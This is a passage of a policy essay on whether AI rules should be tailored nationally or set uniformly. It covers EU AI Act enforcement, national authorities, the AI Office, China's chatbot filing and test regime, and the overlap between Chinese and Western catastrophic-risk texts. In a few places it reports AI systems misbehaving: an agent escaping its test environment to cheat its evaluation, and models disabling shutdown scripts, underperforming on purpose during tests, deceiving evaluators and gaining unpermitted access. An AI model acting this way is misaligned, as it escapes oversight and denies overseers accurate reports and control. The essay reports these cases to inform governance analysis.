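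This theory is a serious argument for tailoring AI governance to national institutions. A ministry could copy the EU's AI Act word for word, name a supervisor and publish a strategy without employing anyone who could evaluate a model. But the theory explains failure a little too easily, since a critic can call any disappointing agency a mimic, even one that has just opened. Its central cases are also poor countries with weak administrations, not EU members. A fair test would be whether an authority has ever refused a product, used a power against a firm that objected or made a company change something.

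The argument counts against copying another country's institutions much more than against requiring the same result. Two countries could both require a developer to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and organise the checking quite differently.

### Naming the authorities

The Act requires two kinds of national authority. A *market surveillance authority* checks AI systems on sale and acts against those that break the rules. A *notifying authority* approves and monitors the bodies that test and certify some high-risk products. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one of each.

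*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that most member states were behind schedule a week before that date. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, gives a fuller count for 17 June 2026.

| Position on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
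|---|---|
| Both authorities named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Bill pending, plan announced or one authority named (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Italy, Slovenia and Finland finished only after the deadline, so at most six governments met it.

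This table does not seem to measure state capacity, since it places Cyprus and Malta ahead of France and Germany, and puts Estonia, which other governments visit to learn about digital administration, in the bottom group. Much of the delay seems to come from how each country makes law. Germany's cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026 that still had to pass both chambers. Poland decided to create a new commission, and its bill cleared the lower house only in June. Spain opened a specialised AI agency in 2023, before the Act existed, but is in the middle group because its notifying authority exists only in a draft law. Cyprus ranks higher after giving every role to its Commissioner of Communications, but that is weak evidence that it can inspect AI better than Spain.

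EU governments have also been late to implement other digital laws. The Commission sent formal notices to 18 states that had failed to appoint a coordinator under the Data Governance Act, Agence Europe reported. In April 2024, the Commission sent notices to six states over the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission sends letter of formal notice to six member states*). Cyprus, Italy, Malta and Slovenia were among the 18, and all four have now named both of their AI authorities. So a missed deadline is weak evidence of what a state can do a few years later. The Commission may open the same kind of infringement procedure over the AI Act.

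The delay harms the public. Since 2 August 2026, national authorities have been responsible for enforcing, against most suppliers, the ban on certain AI practices and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Four days later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the Danish government had still not named its supervisor and that Danes had no national route for complaints. The Future of Life Institute had listed Denmark as finished because of a 2025 law. Perhaps that law covers only part of the Act. Either way, a country can be listed as finished before its citizens have a national route for complaints.

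Some governments may also be able to enforce the Act but prefer not to, a problem that more staff would not solve. An expert quoted by Euronews (2025) warned that member states have "very different political appetites for enforcement" on matters such as biometric identification, and expected the same fragmentation that has been a problem in EU privacy law.

The Act lets each government decide how to structure enforcement, and the results vary widely. Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, the Dutch draft names ten, and a Latvian report suggests 12 to 14. The plans reviewed in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* tend to have one office approve testing bodies and several share market surveillance. With many authorities, the medicines agency can judge medical AI and the financial regulator can judge lending, but a company or a victim may not know whom to call, so each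 state must name a single contact point. A single authority is an obvious contact, but a small office then has to understand every use of AI, from lifts to lending. The Act's duties are uniform, though, and the evidence so far gives no reason to think the EU should have tailored them to each country as well.

### Late standards and new dates

A different shortage, that of technical standards, affected all 27 states and did change the law. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, without saying how accurate a tool that ranks job applicants must be. *Harmonised standards*, technical documents written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply that detail. A firm that follows one is legally presumed to comply, so the firm and the inspector need not argue over the wording of each requirement.

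In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025 on subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. They missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to finish by the end of 2026, after the high-risk rules were due to apply.

The EU's answer was the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, which moved the dates.

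| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Commission's press release on the start of enforcement lists the new dates. The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards or other support were ready, and by a final date at the latest. The adopted law sets fixed dates, so the duties will begin without the standards if the committees are late again. The Korean law firm Hwawoo, quoted by 이 and 남, reminded companies that the EU had postponed the deadline but kept the requirements.

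Supporters of the capacity premise can fairly cite the Omnibus, because the EU asked for more than anyone could deliver and had to retreat. But it gave every state more time rather than letting Bulgaria do less than Finland, because a test method was missing and one good standard would serve all 27 states. Capacity was also not the only reason for the retreat. The *New York Times*, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, blames fears about competitiveness, as well as shortages of staff and money, for slowing the Act.

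National offices will matter more when the postponed duties begin. From December 2027, certain organisations must assess how a high-risk AI system would affect fundamental rights before they start using it, and send the result to their market surveillance authority. They will be unable to send it in a country that has no such authority. The AI Office has drafted a template for the assessment and wants users to test it.

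### The AI Office since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, rather than national offices, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to correct a problem and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It also enforces the labelling rules and prohibitions for products whose supplier built the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest platforms and search engines (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

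The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a count of 36, and the *New York Times* counted about 40 people in AI safety in September. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech trade site AI Founders. The site expects the present team to act mainly on complaints.

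The Office moved quickly at first. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says they went well beyond what the title "Simple request for information" suggested and included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission confirmed the letters on 1 September, the date Mills (2026) gives for them in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. They went to more than 30 companies. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that one set of questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models and the other copyright and transparency, and that firms that give misleading answers risk a fine.

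In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had announced neither a fine nor an order to withdraw a model.

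The Office has 38 safety specialists for more than 30 companies, or about one per company, which is enough to read a developer's safety framework but probably too few to repeat the developer's evaluations. In a November open letter to EU leaders, summarised in the same newsletter, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell ask first for full enforcement of the Act and its Code of Practice, and then for the capacity to check what developers claim about computing power and evaluation results. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

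More staff would not close gaps in the Office's legal powers. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan reports that it did so to cheat on its own evaluation. The Act is meant to address this kind of loss of control, but it generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the Office's authority over the incident was unclear.

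Coordination is a problem even inside the Commission. It has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which is enforced by a different team from the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose work Uuk also summarises, finds that each law covers risks the other does not, and wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments.

Political pressure could matter as much as any of this. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with severe consequences after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law. If the Office never fines an American developer, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it lacked the staff, the legal power or the willingness to do so.

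### Staff, money and powers compared

Britain, South Korea and the United States also have public bodies that test advanced models. The published figures come from different years and count different things, so they support only rough comparisons.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 in July 2026, including 38 in AI safety | About €46.5 million at its launch in 2024 | Can compel access and fine |
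| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | £66 million a year in 2025 | Depends on developers' agreement |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | About a dozen when it opened in November 2024, with a plan for about 30 | Funded through ETRI, a state research institute | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the law |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A small unit in the federal standards agency, NIST | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 | Depends on developers' agreement |

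The British institute had more than twice as many technical staff in 2025 as the EU has in AI safety now, and it has priority access to the country's public supercomputers. Developers can refuse to give it their models, though. The EU can require access but has fewer people to use it. An institution with both the British institute's resources and the EU's legal powers would be much stronger than either, which a ranking by staff or law alone would not show.

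The Korean institute tested 42 models in sixteen months with a staff of a dozen to thirty, so it could hardly have examined each one in great depth. It doesn't enforce the law, so its findings matter only if the ministry acts on them or firms care about them.

The British case also suggests that a state can build capacity quickly. In 2023 the government set up the taskforce that became the institute, and within about two years the institute had one of the largest public teams of its kind. Money helped, and so did London's large pool of AI researchers, which Bulgaria can't copy.

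### Scoring national readiness

Two 2026 studies try to make such comparisons more systematic. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators in six groups, ranging from laws and institutions to testing, incident response and international cooperation. The indicators rest on 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether an official channel for reporting AI incidents exists. The researchers looked for evidence in public documents, then put each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. Each tier requires particular key arrangements, so a country can't make up for a missing regulator by publishing many strategies. The report treats the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements" and gives no overall ranking.

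Countries did best on institutions and worst on the more technical and practical work. About two thirds had stable arrangements for setting standards, and more than half had them for laws and for coordination between agencies. Fewer than 40 percent had stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only about a fifth for controlling how a model is deployed. Two thirds could monitor risks, but only around 40 percent could respond to an incident and learn from it. High-income countries were better prepared overall, though the lowest income group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

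Isomorphic mimicry, in which a country adopts laws without the capacity to carry them out, would produce that pattern. A country that is building a working system would also show it if it passes the law before it hires the testers. One year's data can't distinguish the two. The second assessment will be more useful, because if a country still has the law but no testers after several years, the gap will be harder to explain as a transition.

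The method has two weaknesses. A "no" means that the researchers found no evidence, so governments that publish little look less prepared than they may be. EU regulations also count towards the results of France, Germany and Italy, so some of these countries' indicators measure the EU's capacity. France, for example, can get credit for binding duties on general-purpose models even though Brussels enforces them and France had not finished naming its own authorities in June.

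Prabhakar and colleagues collect a jurisdiction's official instruments, including laws, strategies, funding programmes and guidance, up to a fixed cut-off date. They score the whole set against descriptions of weak and strong provision, tying each score to a particular passage so that others can check it. The criteria include how well the documents cover serious risks, whether named institutions could carry out the commitments, and what protection affected people get. They record computing power, economic size and workforce separately, so wealth does not in itself raise a country's score.

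The study applies its framework to eight jurisdictions (China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU), chosen to test it on different kinds of government. They are not a representative sample, so the results don't show how common an approach is worldwide. Because the framework doesn't estimate whether enforcement succeeds, a government that wrote excellent documents and did nothing with them could score well. The method is therefore a good guide to what a state has promised, but a poor way to detect whether it has adopted the form of regulation without carrying it out.

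### Pooling, borrowing and building capacity

The main reply to the capacity argument is that although states differ in capacity, weak states do not need weaker rules, because a government that lacks a capability can share, borrow or build it.

The clearest case of sharing is the AI Office, which oversees frontier models for all member states. If the EU had left this work to national authorities, 27 governments would have competed for the same few specialists and asked the same few dozen companies the same questions. A panel of 60 independent experts advises both the AI Office and national authorities, so an inspector in Riga can consult scientists Latvia doesn't employ. Similarly, a product certificate from an approved testing body in one member state is valid throughout the EU, so a Belgian manufacturer doesn't have to wait for Belgium to approve a testing body.

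Governments can also buy help. In 2025 the Commission tendered contracts worth about €9 million for outside specialists to help evaluate risks such as weapons and loss of control. A country outside the EU could rely on the British institute's published results, or on joint exercises by the international network of institutes, without repeating the work.

Sharing administrative capacity between member states works best for tasks with few transactions and scarce expertise, such as supervising frontier models. It works badly for supervising how AI is used, because no expert panel can visit every employer that screens applicants with software, and a rejected applicant in Zagreb needs an office in Croatia that answers in Croatian. Each state has to build its own capacity for these tasks, so a weak administration constrains enforcement.

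Borrowed capacity also has drawbacks. A state still needs a few people who can tell what an evaluation left out, such as a local language. The lender may withdraw its help. Importing countries had no say when they lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and a country whose only testers work for a foreign government could lose them in the same way. When states pool capacity, one failure affects them all. If the AI Office gives in to American pressure, all 27 member states lose their supervisor of frontier models at once.

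Limited state capacity is only a limited reason to tailor rules for AI models to each country. South Korea might have set its computing threshold high to limit the number of files its ministry must review. But at the EU's lower threshold, a few dozen companies at most would have to submit files, and those that sell in Europe already prepare similar ones for the AI Office. The ministry could ask for copies. South Korea also has an institute that has tested dozens of models, which gives it more testing experience than most EU governments have.

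When regulating uses of AI, a weak administration has better grounds to ask for less at first. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock would advise it to begin with a problem people already complain about. A government with six inspectors might first apply its rules on high-risk AI to hiring and lending, where rejected applicants can tell inspectors which firms are worth visiting. It could add schools and public benefits once the inspectors have closed some cases.

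## Political aims: what China's rules are meant to prevent

The remaining premise in the case for tailoring is about political aims. Its strong form is that states with different aims cannot share a rule at all, because a rule written for one aim will serve another badly. China is the hardest test. It hosts some of the world's leading AI developers, and its regulator checks chatbots partly to see whether their answers fit the Communist Party's political line. If China and a democracy can share even one part of a rule, the strong form is false.

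### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to release a chatbot. It has to satisfy rules that regulators have added in layers since 2022.

Algorithm registration is the oldest part of China's AI rules. Within ten working days of launch, a company whose recommendation algorithm could shape public opinion or mobilise people must tell the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) the algorithm's type and purpose and submit its own risk assessment. In 2023 the CAC extended this duty to tools that generate or alter text, images and voices. Registration is closer to a notification than a permit, and the CAC states that a registration number is not an endorsement.

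The next layer is much stricter. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment. The Hangzhou company tests its model against a national standard and sends the results to the Zhejiang provincial cyberspace office, along with a description of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The office reviews the file, tries out the model and forwards the case to the CAC in Beijing. The legal term for this is "filing", but the company can't launch until the CAC accepts the file, so it works much like a licence. A company that builds an app on a model already on the CAC's list only has to register with the province.

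The CAC publishes the names of the services it has accepted, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. The total is certainly higher now. It doesn't publish how many it has rejected, so outsiders can't tell how hard the test is to pass.

After launch, labelling rules in force since September 2025 require the company to put a visible or audible mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden mark and warn users when they find it, or when they suspect that a file without one came from AI. Users can ask for a copy without the visible mark if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the company then keeps a record of the request for at least six months. These rules are more detailed than Korea's labelling duty, but their aim is much the same.

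The political aim of China's rules is clearest in what triggers the pre-release check. Only services offered to the public need one, so a model that a company or laboratory develops and uses internally is exempt. This exemption makes much more sense if the main concern is what millions of people will read than if it is a model escaping its developer's control, which could happen before any release. A threshold based on computing power would cover a large internal model but miss a small chatbot that contradicts the government's position on Taiwan.

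### The national test

The national standard that companies test against took effect in November 2025. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), it covers 31 risks and requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The pass marks below come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, the 2024 technical document that the standard is based on.

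| Part of the test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions from the main bank, checked by hand | 1,000 questions drawn at random | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | No more than 5 percent refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items drawn at random | At least 98 percent acceptable |

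The rule against refusing too often also applies to politics. The questions that a model should answer have to cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer has to train the model to answer them acceptably and can't pass by having it avoid politics altogether.

A service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass China's test. That tolerance may be reasonable for offensive remarks, but it would be useless for biological weapons, where a single good answer could be enough to cause serious harm. A government that shared none of China's political aims could still use this test for insults and stereotypes, but any government, including China's, would need a different one for catastrophic risks.

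The standard is formally a recommended one, so in theory a company may show by other means that its service is safe. Few companies are likely to try, because the CAC decides which services can launch.

### Which aims are shared

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- violations of "core socialist values" (8 risks);
- discrimination (9);
- commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and the theft of trade secrets (5);
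- harm to people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health (7);
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice (2).

Most of these risks would be familiar to a regulator in Seoul or Brussels. Twenty-three of the 31 are outside the political group, and KT's Korean list includes most of the same risks. Some of the eight political risks would be familiar too, such as incitement to terrorism and obscene content.

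Some of the disagreement is not visible in the headings, however. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, examined sample questions co-written by one of the bodies that helped draft the standard. In these questions, academic research or public art can count as terrorism or extremism, and advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power. The questions are a commercial supplement and not part of the standard, but they probably show how companies expect the CAC to read it.

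China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some but also praised the government. The researchers reached DeepSeek's model through a provider outside China, so its political training still affected its answers there. One question put to three models proves little about how often this happens, but the result matters for importing countries because Chinese open models are popular abroad. They made up 17.1 percent of worldwide open-model downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8 percent for American models, according to research cited by 凤凰AI研究院's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

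China's security ministry openly states the fear behind the political rules: networks of AI accounts could cheaply mass-produce persuasive arguments that seem to come from humans, and so endanger the Party's hold on power (summarised in Cowhig 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Democracies also worry about AI propaganda, but they want to protect voters' ability to choose a government rather than keep a ruling party in power.

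Other countries have political aims for AI too. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, even when AI drafts the text. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral, which in practice means neutral by his administration's standards. That order covers only government purchases and leaves the public free to use any chatbot, so it is a much weaker control than China's.

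In September 2026 the standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, listed among the security risks of AI that some states use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. The US government regards those controls as protection against the Chinese military. A single rule could not serve both China's aim of securing these supplies and the US aim of restricting them.

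### Why checks before release work in China

The CAC leads regulation of AI services offered to the public and also serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Other bodies pursue other aims. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promotes the industry. The market regulator oversees standards, and the police and the ministries of education, science and industry enforce rules in their own fields.

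Besides passing files to Beijing, provinces register the simpler apps, advise local companies before they apply and supervise them afterwards. Some local governments also legislate to attract AI companies, as Shanghai and Shenzhen did in 2022. A provincial official may therefore supervise a company that the province is trying to help grow.

The system depends on powers that few other governments have. A Chinese company needs state licences to run an online service and can't move its home market elsewhere. If the CAC asks, the company must explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works. The CAC can have apps removed from app stores and foreign services blocked, so American developers can't reach the Chinese public by ignoring the filing rule. The European AI Office, by contrast, mostly supervises companies whose home government may retaliate.

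Strong powers don't guarantee consistent enforcement. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites a finding that the two leading regulators enforce the rules in campaigns that are "selective and uneven" and follow the Party's priorities. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in September that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The CAC checks every public chatbot before launch, but it mainly learns whether the chatbot gives acceptable answers.

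### The turn towards severe risks

Chinese officials and standards bodies have recently paid much more attention to severe risks. TC260 published a safety governance framework in September 2024, a second version in 2025 and a third on 14 September 2026 (网信中国, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The framework is guidance for companies and officials and has no penalties.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into those within the technology itself, those that come from using it, and the wider effects on society. The first group includes models that gain system access without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. The framework mentions reports of a model that disabled its shutdown script, models that did worse on purpose once they noticed a test, and a model that broke out of its test environment into real outside systems.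 The preface adds that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

The framework also calls innovation the first priority and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under supervision with some protection if they make mistakes. It treats open and closed models even-handedly. Outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards, while anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, and its developer can't then repair every copy.

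Legislation may follow. On 31 July 2026 the NDRC said that it would speed up an Artificial Intelligence Law, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, again promised faster legislation, as well as safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, but gave no date or text. 凤凰AI研究院 reports that companies would have to manage risks and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities, with transition periods, guidance and sandboxes for particular industries to reduce the burden. A standard for the whole life cycle could cover training and internal use, which the pre-release check for chatbots misses. The law is still uncertain, because the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it from the 2025 plan.

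In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published on 16 November in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

Analysts disagree about how significant this is. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post that collects early reactions, jacquesthibs (2026) reports Sheehan's view but cautions that the essay may express only the journal's opinion, that it does not call for slower development, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

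The passage was probably deliberate. Eleven days later 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) reprinted it on the journal's website. A reprint by the same publisher isn't independent support, but TC260's warning about self-improving AI came from a different body two months earlier. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements, including a call to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development and selects encouraging examples, as the title suggests. Together, these texts are good evidence that fear of losing control of AI is now acceptable in official Chinese writing, but weak evidence about what the government will require of companies.

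Most of the essay is about other matters, including the gap between rich and poor countries and the harm done by export controls. But 青原 also argues explicitly that every state should have the right to choose a model of governance that suits its national conditions, and rejects a single regulatory template.

### Why a shared standard might be empty or illegitimate

Critics of a single standard for safe AI predict that one written by Chinese, European and American officials would be empty, because each side could agree only to wording vague enough to fit its own aims.

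The Chinese term for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials use it for protection against accidents, crime and threats to Party rule. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge that included red-teaming. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it a surprising agreement between leading developers in China and the United States. China Media Project replied that ten of the signatories had helped draft the national standard, in which red-teaming includes testing for political loyalty. Both readings can be right, since a company may test for both dangerous abilities and forbidden opinions. But a company's statement that it red-teams its models doesn't show which kind of testing it has done.

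Tsinghua CISS, a security policy centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues more broadly that the United States, Europe and China each describe AI risk in the way that helps them most. In its account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies essential partners, European talk of ethics extends Europe's expertise in regulation, and Chinese talk of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. The warning about motives is fair, but a danger can be real even when a government has a selfish reason for pointing it out.

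青原 presents a Chinese view that concedes much of the critics' case. According to the essay, Western countries start from individual rights, while developing countries weigh those rights together with public interests and the right to develop. It concludes that governments therefore draw different ethical lines on deepfakes and data use, and that agreement on principles does not automatically become agreement on rules.

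The charge of illegitimacy is about what a standard would endorse. If the EU recognised the CAC's approval of a chatbot as proof of safety, European officials would be vouching for a test that a model can fail by discussing Taiwan's democratisation honestly. They would also lend the test prestige, and companies might find it easiest to build one model that offends neither side. Chinese critics make a similar complaint. 青原 accuses some countries of exporting a single set of values through small clubs that exclude the developing world. A standard that a few rich democracies wrote without China would have little authority in Beijing.

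These are strong arguments against a shared rule on content. Better translation or clearer drafting wouldn't help, because the duties differ and so do the correct answers to test questions. But the arguments don't yet show that China and the West can't share rules on other subjects.

### Agreeing only on catastrophes

The counterargument is that governments can agree to prevent a few disasters without agreeing on what citizens may read. An AI-assisted epidemic, for example, would threaten both the Communist Party and the European Commission. *Governing AI before it governs us* (Jia and Wang, 2026), published in the state-owned *China Daily*, proposes starting with technical safety standards, which it calls "the lowest common denominator among states". Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, wants China and the United States to agree on minimum standards for two dangers, loss of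 control and malicious misuse. In an interview in 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), he suggests they start by monitoring, reporting and responding to incidents, and then bring in other countries.

Chinese and Western texts overlap on these dangers. One frontier developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and says deception and self-replication could lead to it. TC260 and California's SB 53 describe nearly the same behaviour. SB 53 treats a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident when the deception increases catastrophic risk.

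| Danger | Chinese text | Western text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Framework 3.0: models that refuse shutdown, deceive evaluators or gain access without permission | EU Code of Practice; SB 53 |
| Cyberattacks | Framework 3.0: attacks by unskilled people with AI help, and by AI agents acting on their own | EU Code of Practice; SB 53 |
| Weapons | Framework 1.0: help for non-experts who want nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | EU Code of Practice; SB 53 |
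| Mass manipulation | State security ministry: AI networks that threaten Party rule | EU Code of Practice: harmful manipulation |

The first three rows show real overlaps, and the one on weapons goes back at least to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The overlap in the last row is weaker. Both sides could use a test of how persuasive a model is, but they disagree about who the victims of manipulation are, and critics of China would add that its government is a likely manipulator.

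Experts also write such texts together. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge helped lead the World Internet Conference programme that produced *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. None of these measures depends on content rules. However, the report doesn't represent any government's position, and it leaves out military AI, where agreement would be hardest. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant in talks between Chinese and American experts likewise says that many on both sides have similar concerns, whatever their politics.

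Governments have also reached some agreement. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks in 2023, and a year later Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to 凤凰AI研究院. After meeting Xi in November, President Trump said they would create "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs notes that China's published record of the meeting gives little detail.

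Chinese officials also say they want common standards. 东方财富网's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026) quotes Wang Ruomeng as saying that no company or country can solve AI safety alone, and reports a call for countries to develop safety standards together and coordinate warnings about vulnerabilities. An NDRC plan in July had already proposed sharing information on cyber threats, according to 第一财经's *事关人工智能，国家发展改革委，最新发布* (2026). China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to the market regulator's count in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). But 49 of them concern particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, where political aims seldom conflict. A better example of cooperation is a proposed guideline on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and model poisoning, which China wrote with several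 other countries.

### What still stands in the way

China's binding check before release is mainly about content, and its warnings about loss of control are in non-binding guidance. The EU's duties on systemic risk are binding. Under an agreement on catastrophic risks, China would therefore have to make new law or add tests of dangerous capabilities to its existing check. Adding tests would be fairly easy because the CAC already receives test results from every public service through the filing system, but internal models would need a new trigger for testing.

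Chinese authors also disagree about where to begin. Jia and Wang would start with safety standards, but 青原 recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there. A common rule on loss of control could then be years away, even though the same essay contains the warning about human survival.

Lack of trust is the greater obstacle. A government can't easily check whether a rival's laboratory has tested an unreleased model for its ability to attack power grids, though it can find out whether a rival's chatbot discusses Taiwan by asking it. Sharing the test results could also reveal an offensive capability. After the June export controls on Anthropic's models, the United States has little reason to tell Beijing in detail what such models can do.

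Cold War history gives a partial answer. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, despite deep political differences between the Soviet Union and the other two, including over free speech. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to verify a ban.

AI is harder to observe than a nuclear explosion, so a Chinese-American rule would probably have to begin with the parts that need the least inspection. The two governments can report an escaped AI agent to each other without sharing their models, test results or censorship rules. They would share an aim and a reporting channel, but each would keep its own enforcement body and sanctions. Political differences give China and the democracies good reason to write separate rules on content, but much less reason to refuse a shared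 rule on reporting escaped agents.

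## The case for uniform international standards

Advocates of uniform standards mainly argue that AI can harm countries that have no say over its safeguards. For example, an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can damage a hospital network in Manila. Advocates also argue that firms will move to escape strict rules, that following many rulebooks is expensive, and that companies will tend to settle on the strictest rules anyway. Critics have a serious answer to each argument, and some object to any single standard, however well written.

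### Harm that crosses borders

A government might refuse a safety measure that would benefit the world as a whole. Suppose, hypothetically, that a measure costs the country hosting an AI developer 4 units, counting slower releases and lost revenue, and cuts expected harm worldwide by 10, for a net gain of 6. If the host country bears only a quarter of the harm, the measure saves it 2.5, so a government that answers only to its own voters would decline. It would act alone only if its country bore more than 40 percent of the harm.

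An international standard could make the host take account of the other 7.5. An importing country can do much less by itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on Britain's approach to AI, warns that overly strict and broad British rules could deny people in Britain the technology's benefits without much reducing global risk.

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the American economist Wallace Oates set out his decentralisation theorem, which covers public services that affect only the area providing them and that a central government can't provide more cheaply. For these services, letting each area choose the level that suits its people is always at least as good as giving every area the same level.

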